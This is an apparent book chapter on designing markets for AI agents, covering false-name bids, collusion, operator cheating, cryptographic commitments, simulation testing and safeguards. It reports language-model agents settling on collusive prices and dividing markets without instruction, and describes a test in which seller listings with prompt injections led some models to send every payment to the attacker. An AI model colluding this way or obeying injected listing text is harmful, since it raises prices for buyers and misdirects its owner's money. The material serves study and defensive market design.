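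VCG resists false names when all agents have gross-substitutes valuations, as with identical units when each extra unit is worth less to an agent than the last. The agents' bids must meet this condition too, not only their true values. Yokoo and colleagues warn that if one agent falsely bids as if its goods were complements, false names could become profitable for another. An operator relying on this result should therefore accept only bids that satisfy the gross-substitutes condition.

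For other valuations, the loss can be severe. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, proved that with $m$ goods, no deterministic false-name-proof rule can guarantee more than

$$\frac{2}{m+1}$$

of the best welfare. Their proof assumes that the rule treats all goods alike, and that the winner of everything still wins if the operator adds a good that only it wants. The limit is 67% for two goods, 18% for ten and 6.5% for thirty. Selling all the goods as one lot in a second-price auction is false-name-proof and guarantees $1/m$.

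For agents that each want one bundle, Iwasaki and colleagues designed an "adaptive reserve price" rule that reaches the limit. With two slots, the highest bid for the pair wins if it is at least twice the lower of the two best single-slot bids. Otherwise the two single-slot bidders win, and each pays at least half of the bid for the pair. In the original market, A's 10 is less than twice B's 6, so B and C win and pay 5 each. D can't repeat its trick against A, because its two identities would pay at least 10 in total. But if B's value were 4, A would win, for a welfare of 10, although giving the slots to B and C would yield 11.

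Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that an operator who cares about welfare should tolerate false names and keep VCG. Suppose adding goods to a bundle can raise another good's marginal value by at most a factor of $\alpha$. If bids obey the same limit and bidders never risk a loss, every Nash equilibrium of VCG achieves at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the maximum welfare, however many names agents use. When $\alpha$ is 2, the guarantee is one third, compared with 6.5% for a false-name-proof rule with thirty goods.

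This is a good argument when goods are only mildly complementary. It doesn't help in the slot market, where no finite $\alpha$ exists because a second slot raises the first one's contribution from 0 to 10. It also ignores who bears the loss, which matters to a seller whose revenue falls from 8 to 0 even if welfare falls by only a fifth.

### Checking who is behind the agents

The operator can also make identities harder to get. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, observe that ordinary mechanism design implicitly treats an extra identity as infinitely expensive, while most work on false names treats it as free. In their example, a reward of 10 is split equally among all identities, and each identity costs 0.10. A participant facing three others nets 2.40 with one identity and 3.80 with two. Extending their calculation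 shows that the participant nets the most with 14. An identity would have to cost at least 1.50 to make a second one unprofitable.

Fees are a clumsy deterrent because the operator must charge honest agents too. D would pay the fee on both identities, so a fee of 4 would cancel its gain of 8. But A gains only 2 by winning against an honest D, so the same fee would make A lose money.

Checking identities after the bids are in is more precise. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) proposes asking only some bidders to prove who they are. The operator must question at least two identities from every set of bids that one owner could have profited from submitting. It discards any that don't answer and runs the sale again. D can answer for only one of its two winning names, so it loses the other, and A wins. Under VCG, the operator only needs to check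 the winners in each run, because a losing bid never lowers anyone's payment, so most losing bidders can stay anonymous.

Markets of AI agents need such checks because anyone can copy an agent cheaply. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on public blockchains. By May 2026 it had more than 170,000 registered agents, but just 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated false identities. Removing those reviewers left more than three quarters of rated agents on two of the three blockchains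 with no valid ratings. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an agent has no body to tie an identity to, so tests that a person can pass only once don't help. A valid credential isn't enough either, because hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same one at once (*AI Identity*, 2026). The operator therefore needs to count owners instead of agents, and treat all bids from one owner as a single bid. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) expects platforms to require agents to be tied to a legal identity for this reason, but warns that this involves collecting personal data. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a possible compromise, a credential that links several agents to one owner without revealing who the owner is. But an owner could still set up several companies or borrow a friend's credential.

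A market can limit what false identities achieve even where nobody can check owners. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces reputation scores with a network in which each agent trusts others up to a fixed amount. A payment goes through only along a chain of agents with enough unused trust. If honest agents have extended two links of 10 each to an attacker's group, they can lose at most 20, however many identities the group contains. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities, and approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. The system protects buyers from sellers with invented reputations, but it wouldn't stop D, which pays for what it wins.

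### Agreements between owners

Checking identities doesn't reveal collusion between genuine owners. In the original slot market, B and C bid 6 and 7 and pay 3 and 4. If both raise their bids to 10, they pay nothing, for the same reason that D's identities paid nothing. The slots still go to the right owners, but the operator loses its revenue of 7. If B and C valued their slots at only 2 and 3, the same bids would take the slots from A and reduce welfare from 10 to 5.

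Neither agent has a reason to break this agreement. Once C bids 10, B gets its slot for free even without raising its own bid, so B's higher bid only lowers C's price. The agreement is risky only if they misjudge A's bid. If A bid 18, B and C would still win with bids of 10 each, but they would each pay 8 for slots worth 6 and 7.

A collusive agreement is less stable when winners pay their own bids. Suppose two owners value an item at 10 and 8, and agree that the first will bid 1 and the second nothing. In a first-price auction, the second can break the agreement by bidding 1.01 and gain 6.99. In a second-price auction, the first could bid its full 10 and still pay nothing. The second would have to pay 10 to win an item it values at 8, so it has no reason to break the agreement.

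False names can also hurt colluding owners. A bidding ring that shares its savings gives members a reason to join under several names and collect several shares. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna proved that no bidding ring in a second-price auction can be both fully efficient and immune to this.

### Collusion that agents learn

Agents can also arrive at high prices without any agreement. Most early evidence came from Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each action will earn in each situation. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes experiments with others, and updates the table with the results.

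In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two such programs set prices for competing products. Each product cost 1 to make. Firms competing for a single period would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both would charge about 1.92. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. With four firms, the programs still earned over half of the extra profit.

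Critics doubted that firms would use such programs, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and competitors could exploit them. Language models need no training in the market itself. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same kind of market. Two agents, each told in everyday language to maximise long-term profit, saw all past prices and their own sales. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that their rival was a program. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

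Small changes in the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. To find out why, the researchers returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run. Prices rose substantially, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause. The August 2026 update of the study found similar results with GPT-5.2 and in auctions where winners pay their bids.

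Agents can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply, and came to specialise in different ones without being told to. Suppose each product costs nothing to make and its price is 1 minus the total quantity supplied. If two firms compete in both products, each product's price is 1/3. If each firm instead supplies a different product, the price rises to 1/2, so buyers pay 50% more per unit and each firm's profit rises by an eighth.

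### Whether learned collusion survives outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments pair similar agents in small, stable markets. Jussi Keppo and colleagues argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that real markets are less favourable to collusion. In their experiments, similar language-model agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience and to 7% when they had access to different data. Adding competitors, or pairing language models with Q-learning programs, broke up the collusion. Differences in model size did not break it up, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one.

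Fish and colleagues, however, still found high prices with random noise, unequal demand and different pricing algorithms. The two groups' findings partly agree, since a 7% to 10% increase is smaller but still leaves prices above the competitive level. Evidence from real firms suggests that the problem isn't confined to simulations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in German local markets with only two petrol stations, margins rose once both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. Such studies can't show what the software was doing, and firms that adopt it may differ in other ways.

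The risk therefore seems greatest in markets with a few long-term sellers that can see each other's prices and use similar agents. A market with dozens of varied bidders is safer, but it could be less varied than it looks if many of them use copies of one popular model.

### Remedies against learned collusion

In 2022 Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that Q-learning programs settled on low bids when winners paid their own bids, but not in second-price auctions. In a pay-your-bid auction, a program has an incentive to outbid its rival by just one step, which helps the two return to low bids after experimenting. However, second-price auctions are the ones in which deliberate agreements are stable. An operator who mainly fears agreements between owners therefore has a reason to prefer pay-your-bid rules, while one who mainly fears that software will settle on low bids without an agreement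 should prefer second-price rules.

Better information can also make agents compete more. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bidding became more competitive when the operator told bidders the lowest bid that would have won. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found something similar for pricing programs, which set much lower prices if they learned what every possible price would have earned instead of only the one they chose. But publishing bids by name would make it easier for agents to punish a rival that competes. The operator should therefore tell each agent the lowest bid that would have won, without saying who bid what.

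Telling agents not to collude seems to do little. In 2026, Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban in the agents' prompts with a system of published rules, automatic monitoring and penalties. Without either, severe collusion occurred in 50% of simulated markets. The ban didn't reliably reduce that figure, while the system with penalties cut it to 5.6%. A real operator would find enforcement harder, because high prices may also come from rising costs that it can't observe.

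A minimum price limits the damage even when the operator can't detect collusion. With a minimum of 3 for each slot, B and C would pay 6 in total for their false bids of 10, and D would pay 6 for its two identities. But a slot may go unsold if the only interested owner values it at less than 3.

Owners can't escape responsibility by blaming their agents. Fish and colleagues cite Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

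### When the operator cheats

Suppose the bids in a sealed second-price auction are 10 and 6. The winner should pay 6, but the operator can claim that somebody bid 9.90, and the winner can't tell. If two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the minimum price is 1/2, an honest operator earns $5/12$ on average, while one that always charges winners their full bids earns $7/12$, or 40% more. If agents suspect this, they will bid below their values and the auction will no longer be truthful. In McAfee's exchange, an operator could report the excluded bid and ask as 7.90 and 4.10 instead of 6 and 5, and keep 7.60 instead of 2.

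Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li called an auction credible if the operator can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no bidder could detect. In 2020 they proved a trilemma for selling one item. Under standard assumptions about bidders' values, a revenue-maximising auction can have at most two of three properties: it is credible, it is dominant-strategy truthful, and it finishes in one round.

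| Revenue-maximising auction, with the best minimum price | One round | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sealed pay-your-bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A pay-your-bid auction is credible because the winner knows exactly what it should pay. In an ascending auction, the operator can pretend that a rival is still bidding, but it doesn't know when the last real bidder will leave. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one real bidder remains at a price $p$ of at least 1/2. Pushing the price up to $q$ earns, on average,

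$$\frac{q(1-q)}{1-p},$$

which falls as $q$ rises above 1/2. The operator does best to stop at $p$. In a sealed auction it faces no such risk, since it has already seen the winner's bid.

This trade-off has affected real markets. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) note that advertising exchanges moved from second-price to pay-your-bid auctions partly because buyers wanted transparency. An ascending auction would have been too slow because these exchanges complete each sale in milliseconds.

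### How cryptography restrains the operator

Ferreira and Weinberg found a way around the trilemma with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. An agent combines its bid with a long random number, runs both through a function that scrambles them, and publishes the result. Nobody can read the bid from the result. When the agent later reveals the bid and the random number, anyone can check that they match. The auction has two rounds:

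1. Each agent sends the operator a commitment to its bid and puts down a deposit.
2. The operator passes all the commitments on to all the agents.
3. The agents reveal their bids, and the operator applies second-price rules with a minimum price.
4. Any identity that doesn't reveal its bid loses its deposit and can't win.

The operator can still invent bidders, but it must fix their bids before seeing the real ones. One false bid of 9 then works like a minimum price of 9, and the operator has already chosen the best minimum price. It might instead enter many false bids and reveal only those just below the winner's, but it would then lose a deposit for each higher bid it kept hidden.

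With suitable deposits, the auction is truthful, revenue-maximising and credible if very high values are rare enough. If they are more common, it may not be credible, because the operator can show different agents different sets of commitments. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) extends the guarantee to more distributions of values by having everyone post commitments on a public record, such as a blockchain.

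Limited computation helps the designer here, because an operator with unlimited computing power could find two different bids that match the same commitment and reveal whichever suited it. With a standard 256-bit function, this takes about $3 \times 10^{38}$ attempts, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. This protection is more reliable than hoping that agents won't find profitable lies, which are hard to find only in the worst case. Cryptographers choose functions that they believe are hard to break for nearly every random input. That hardness is still an assumption, and nobody could rely on it if P equalled NP.

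A commitment fixes the bids but doesn't show that the operator applied the rules to them. The operator could show this by publishing all the bids, but a record of what owners were willing to pay would help rivals in later sales. The operator can instead publish a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that, under the rules, the bids inside the published commitments lead to the announced allocation and payments.

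Such a proof needn't repeat the operator's whole search for the best allocation. In the slot market, the operator can show that prices of 6 for the morning and 7 for the afternoon leave no agent with a positive gain. No allocation can then be worth more than 13, the value of serving B and C. The proof can establish this without disclosing the prices or the bids. Proving that an allocation is the best is harder when no set of item prices gives an exact bound, as with three agents that each want a different pair out of three goods.

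Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in 2023 that an operator can keep the rules secret. It commits to them in advance, proves that they are truthful, and later proves that each outcome follows from them. A company could use this method for a learned menu that it doesn't want competitors to copy. But these zero-knowledge proofs can't show that every bidder is real, or that the operator didn't ignore a bid before recording it.

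### Fee auctions on blockchains

The problem becomes much harder when the operator can also collude with bidders, as on blockchains. Users bid for limited space in the next block of transactions, and whoever produces that block chooses which transactions to include and their order. Aldridge describes the resulting profits as an institutionalised form of front-running, in which someone who sees an order coming trades ahead of it.

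Suppose a block has one space left, the bids are 10 and 6, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The producer can ask the losing user to raise its bid to 9.90, and the two can share the extra 3.90 that the winner pays. Commitments don't prevent this, because the false bid comes from a real user who agreed to it in advance.

Hao Chung and Elaine Shi proved in 2023 that when block space is limited, no useful fee auction can be truthful for users and also make a deal between the producer and even one user unprofitable. Even with unlimited space, an auction with both properties must give the producer no revenue from fees. Ethereum's rules come close to such an auction. A formula sets a basic fee from the demand for earlier blocks, and the system destroys that fee instead of paying it to the producer. Tim Roughgarden showed that users can then bid honestly and deals are unprofitable, except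 when demand suddenly jumps and the basic fee is too low.

Cryptography helps only partly. Shi, Chung and Ke Wu studied auctions in which several producers jointly compute the result without any of them seeing the bids. This allows some, but not all, of the rules that would otherwise be impossible. An agent market should therefore avoid giving one party control over both the order of trades and the revenue from them.

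### Which rule resists which abuse

The table shows whether each abuse can bring a gain within one sale.

| Rule | One owner uses several names | Owners agree on their bids | Operator invents or misreports bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price, fixed in advance | No | No | No |
| Pay-your-bid auction for one good | No | Yes, but members are tempted to break the agreement | No |
| Sealed second-price auction for one good | No | Yes, and the agreement is stable | Yes, without commitments |
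| Ascending auction for one good | No | Yes, and the agreement is stable | No, with the best minimum price |
| McAfee's exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VCG for bundles | Yes, unless all bids fit gross substitutes | Yes, and the agreement can be stable | Yes |
| Adaptive reserve price, for agents that want one bundle | No | Yes, but two winners together still pay at least the best bid for everything | Yes |

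A posted price is the only rule that resists false identities, collusion and a dishonest operator, but it protects only the current sale. If the operator lowers later prices when owners refuse, owners can gain by refusing together, and one owner can use several names to make demand look weaker than it is.

VCG needs the most protection. An operator that wants VCG's welfare guarantee for bundles should check the owners behind winning bids, set minimum prices and have bidders post commitments on a public record. These measures don't stop B and C from bidding 10 each. If the same few owners win every week and pay little more than the minimum, the operator should bring in more bidders for single slots or switch to posted prices.

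## Testing the market and limiting damage

Commitments and identity checks can hold bidders and operators to the rules, but they don't show how real agents will behave under them. An operator can find that out by running the agents in a simulated market. Because the operator sets the owners' values in the simulation, it can compute the best possible result and measure how far the agents fall short. Some failures will get past any test, so the market also needs limits on how much damage a single failure can do.

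### Measuring welfare against the optimum

The operator should first test the planned rules with agents that run on several different models. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built an environment for such tests at Microsoft, in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A complete order was worth twice the average price of its items, and an order missing any item or extra was worth nothing.

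The agents searched a directory, exchanged messages, received offers and paid. The researchers measured consumer welfare, the value customers received minus what they paid, which leaves out the businesses' gains. When agents were given the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum. When agents had to write their own searches, the commercial models did worse but still beat a simple rule of picking the cheapest business with the right menu.

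Longer lists of search results worsened outcomes. A companion article, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, reports an optimum of about 2,200 for the larger market.

| Model | Welfare with 3 search results | Welfare with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

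The article's text gives GPT-5's lower figure as 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44% fall the paper reports. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini contacted over a hundred businesses and did worse than with three.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the loss came from models accepting offers too quickly. Every model that could reliably complete purchases favoured the first offer it received. GPT-4o took it 100% of the time in one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93% and Gemini 87%. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. Replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so businesses would do better to invest in speed than in quality or price.

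An operator can find the cause of low welfare by comparing how agents do with ideal matches and with their own searches. If they do badly even with ideal matches, they can't handle the task and need simpler choices. If they do badly only with their own searches, the directory needs improvement. If they accept the first offer they receive, the operator should hold all offers until a deadline and show them together.

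In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up from 2026, buyers using newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) nearly always closed a deal but still captured almost none of the gap between their own limit and the seller's. Telling GPT-5.4 to push harder raised its share by only 12 percentage points. Total welfare was still nearly perfect, because the price only divides the gain between buyer and seller. The operator should therefore record each side's gain as well as the total. If one side regularly gets nothing, posted prices or an exchange would protect it better than bargaining.

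An exchange also needs testing. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), 11 buyers and 11 sellers traded continuously, as on a stock exchange, with values and costs from \$0.75 to \$3.25. The largest possible gain was \$7.50 a round. Over five rounds, agents using GPT-5.4 mini captured 87% of it on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70% and the full GPT-5.4 53%. GPT-5.4's agents kept improving their offers by a cent and never closed the gap between bids and asks.

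Given honest bids, McAfee's exchange would have captured the whole \$7.50 in a single step, at a price of \$2.00. An operator that sees results like GPT-5.4's should therefore try collecting one sealed bid from each agent before blaming the models.

### Checking that the test measures the market

A simulation can produce convincing figures that mean very little. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested two rules for hotel bookings. One barred sellers from asking about a buyer's budget, and the other barred them from forcing optional extras into the basic package. In the original test, agents under these rules also used a different offer form, which let buyers choose extras one by one. Zhu and Chang then gave everyone the same form.

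| Size of model (parameters) | Welfare gain, different forms | Welfare gain, same form |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Most of the apparent benefit for the smaller models had come from the form. An operator should therefore change one thing at a time.

The operator should also repeat each run. The four buyers who seemed to benefit most gained an average of 229 in single runs, but only 38 in three more runs of the same cases. Results for identical cases had a standard deviation of about 48. With that much noise, the operator needs about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 for one kind of buyer.

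Simple programs with known behaviour make useful controls. The two rules lowered welfare by 24.5 with a scripted seller that maximised its profit perfectly, but raised it by 18.7 with one that forced wasteful extras on buyers. Buyers gained 44.0 in both cases, so measuring only their gains would have made the rules look beneficial even when they lowered welfare.

### Searching for profitable deviations

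Next, the operator should estimate how much each agent could gain by departing from its usual strategy. The operator keeps the other agents' strategies fixed, gives a stronger model the rules and one owner's true values, and asks it to find a strategy that earns that owner more. The stronger model needs many attempts, since a real bidder could experiment for months. The operator then tests the best strategy in fresh simulations, because the best result from hundreds of attempts will be partly due to luck.

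Records of past sales can't replace this search. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) points out that a benchmark built from observed contracts can omit profitable deviations that firms haven't tried. A capable searcher is likely to find them, as the models tested by Hoshino and colleagues often did under the Boston rule.

Under a dominant-strategy truthful rule, any gain from lying that survives retesting means that the software doesn't match the theorem, perhaps because the solver stopped before finding the optimum, or that one of the theorem's assumptions is false. Under other rules, the operator should compare the gain with the cost of the search. If \$2 of computing finds a lie that earns \$3 per sale, the operator should expect to see it in every sale and should change the payments before the market opens. As with learned auctions, a search that finds no profitable lie doesn't prove that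 the rules are truthful.

### Mixing strong and weak agents

The operator then assigns strong and weak models to the same owners in turn and compares what those owners earn. Anthropic did this with real people in Project Deal. Winning more business doesn't show that an owner is better off, because an agent can win work by underbidding its rivals, as GPT-OSS-120B did to take the largest share of work in the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

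When some owners get worse results than others, the operator can test why by giving every agent its owner's exact values. If the gap disappears, the weak agents had misunderstood their owners and need to interview them better. If it remains, the rules reward skill at bargaining or strategy, and the operator can switch to a truthful sealed-bid format or posted prices, or offer every owner a competent default agent.

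### Adding erratic and hostile participants

Some test agents should bid at random, enter absurdly high bids, repeat old messages or stop replying halfway through. Others should do harm on purpose. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) offers a useful way to model these harmful agents. It solves each market once for typical bidding and once for bidders who lower welfare as much as they can while giving up at most 5% of their own best gain. If welfare collapses in the second case, the rules work only when bidders choose not to harm others, which they have little reason to do.

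Sellers can also manipulate buyers. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add false awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors to their descriptions. Two other versions contained "prompt injections", text that imitates system instructions and tells agents whom to pay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the tactics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest injection. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b sent every payment to the attacker under injection. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b also paid more to businesses with false awards and reviews.

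Ordinary sales language can also do damage. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents choosing software tools gave checkable claims no more weight than praise. Praise next to a written numeric limit drew them towards tools that couldn't do the job. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) has sellers invent product features and measures the share of buyers who relied on a false one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures a marketing phrase's effect as the price premium it can offset, so an operator can see how much an honest seller would have to cut its price to compete.

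If such tactics work, the operator should make sellers state prices and features in fixed fields that software can check, and keep free text out of the final comparison. It should also shuffle the options. Bansal and colleagues found that the leading models had little preference for list position, but the later *Advertising to Agents* found that models generally chose the first of two identical listings more often, by about 72 percentage points, though Claude preferred the second.

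### Removing one rule at a time

A complicated market may contain rules that achieve nothing. The operator can find them by switching off each rule in turn, as *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) does with a market inside an AI system. Its agents work together on a problem, such as a question about company accounts. At each step, the agents that judge themselves suited to the situation bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, while any reward for solving the problem goes to the agent acting at the time. Money therefore flows back to agents whose work made the later steps valuable.

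Agents also pay rent. Those that run out of money are replaced by corrected versions, and rich ones produce slightly altered copies. The researchers call the first process exploration and the second exploitation. According to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), these societies have 10 to 17 agents.

| Version | Average accuracy on finance questions |
|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% |
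| Without exploitation | 33.5% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% |
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% |

Removing the auction lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, but the group still beat the single agent. Renewing the population mattered far more. In mathematics, the best run rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the single agent's 51.9%, but the average across runs was only 43.9%.

The approach can still save money. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents running on a cheap model recovered 82% of a stronger model's accuracy advantage on one task, at about a tenth of its cost.

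None of this shows how rival owners' agents would bid. In *Economy of Minds* all the agents share one model and serve one goal, and their bids are fixed when they enter. A newcomer gets a bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so that it wins once and the system can try it out.

### Repeating the tests when models change

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotels. The models' average booked prices ranged from \$247 to \$393 a night. Five models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. Models from the same family also differed. GPT-5.4 would pay about \$107 for an extra point in a hotel's review score, while its Mini version would pay \$222 and its Nano version \$500. An owner who switches to a cheaper version may therefore get an agent with different preferences.

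The models in all these studies are already behind the frontier, so their exact scores are weak evidence about a market opening now. The operator should keep a fixed set of test markets and rerun them when a vendor updates a model or many owners switch to a new one. If the test results change, the operator can move to rules with stronger guarantees, or require notice of model changes and a fresh test before an updated agent may trade.

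### Clearing trades in batches

Even agents that bid honestly may waste resources on being fast. Suppose a seller offers an hour of processor time at 10, and news of a breakdown elsewhere raises its value to 12. In a continuous market, the first agent to accept gains 2, even if it is only a moment ahead of the others. In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed collecting orders over a short interval and clearing them together at one price. The agents then have to compete on price, which pushes it towards 12. The seller also has time to withdraw its old offer.

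If one agent is a millisecond faster than another and the market clears once a second, the lead matters only when news arrives in the last millisecond before clearing, or one time in a thousand. Language models' response times differ by much more than a millisecond. If one model answers in 1 second and another in 30, the faster agent still has an advantage about 10% of the time when the market clears every five minutes, and the average order waits two and a half minutes.

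That delay is the main drawback, because no new price can form between clearings. Aldridge reviews evidence from Taiwan, which switched its stock exchange from batches to continuous trading in 2020. Trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, but faster traders took more of the benefit and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. European regulators found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in periodic auctions were tied to prices from other markets. An agent market for a new kind of good may have no outside price to use.

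Batch auctions therefore suit goods for which relevant news arrives on a schedule. A data centre that publishes its free capacity every hour can hold an auction every hour and lose little. When news arrives unpredictably, the operator should clear the market more often and accept some racing.

### Price limits and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Tomašev and colleagues describe trading algorithms as the trigger, while Aldridge concludes that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but didn't start it. Both can be right if a different kind of program triggered the crash. US regulators traced it to a fund's software that sold 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about \$4.1 billion, at a pace tied to trading volume and without regard to price. High-frequency traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and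 so sped up the selling.

An automatic five-second trading halt stopped the fall in the futures market. Meanwhile, some shares traded for a cent and others for \$100,000, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The US has since introduced price bands for individual shares, which prevent trades too far from the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

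An agent market can use the same tools when many copies of one model make the same error. The pause gives owners time to investigate, and the price band limits what they can lose before then. But bands also delay justified price changes. If a price may move 20% between five-minute pauses, a justified doubling takes at least 15 minutes, and worthwhile trades fail in the meantime.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt. In January 2016 China began stopping share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after 7%. Regulators suspended the rule after it closed the market early twice in four days. An operator should test its halts with agents that know the threshold, because those agents may cause the fall that the halt was meant to stop.

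### Spending mandates and confirmation by owners

An owner can also limit one agent's mistakes directly. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates". An owner can sign the exact basket and price when present, or sign limits in advance when away, such as one morning slot for at most 6.

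The owner needs to limit total spending as well as the price of each purchase, because an agent stuck in a loop could buy 20 slots at 6 each and spend 120. If a seller can read these limits in the agent's mandate, it learns the most it can charge, a danger Varian described in 1995. The operator should therefore check the limits privately and tell the seller only whether the payment is valid.

Asking owners to confirm purchases uses up the attention that agents are supposed to save. At 30 seconds each, checking 200 purchases a day takes 100 minutes, while checking only the largest 5% takes five minutes. Shahidi and colleagues treat deciding when an agent should defer to its owner as a central design problem. Bansal and colleagues favour human control for high-stakes purchases. But Project Deal's participants hardly noticed when a weaker agent had cost them money, so owners asked to confirm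 purchases will probably catch a wrong item more reliably than a poor price.

### Separating the agents' economy from the human one

Tomašev and colleagues propose a "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets for agents with controlled connections to the human economy. They classify such economies by whether they were designed or arose without a plan, and by how easily events in the agent economy affect the human one and vice versa. By default, they expect an unplanned economy with few barriers between the two. Markets in high-risk sectors might instead start in a sealed sandbox and open up after testing.

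A separate currency is one possible barrier. Suppose a company gives its research teams' agents a million tokens for buying computing time and exchanges at most 10,000 tokens a day for money. If a faulty agent wins every token overnight, the company can lose only 10,000 tokens' worth of money before someone steps in. The barrier protects the company's research less well, because the computing time may still go to the wrong teams.

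The same barrier delays honest participants who want to withdraw their earnings or bring in more money to meet an urgent need. It also becomes less effective as more of the economy moves inside, because a crash there would then hurt people directly. No single operator controls how open the barrier is. If one market restricts withdrawals and its competitors don't, owners may leave, so Tomašev and colleagues see maintaining the barrier as a collective action problem.

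### Who answers for losses

Payment protocols record who authorised what, but existing law and card rules mostly determine who pays. A signed mandate is evidence that can help an owner prove that an agent exceeded its limits, or a seller prove that it didn't.

An owner whose agent makes a bad deal within its limits will usually bear the loss. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts between "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed them. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to \$50, but an owner who gave an agent the card has probably authorised it to pay in general. The law is unsettled on whether a payment counts as unauthorised if the agent ignored its instructions or if hidden text in a seller's listing misled it.

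Businesses are less able to avoid liability by blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

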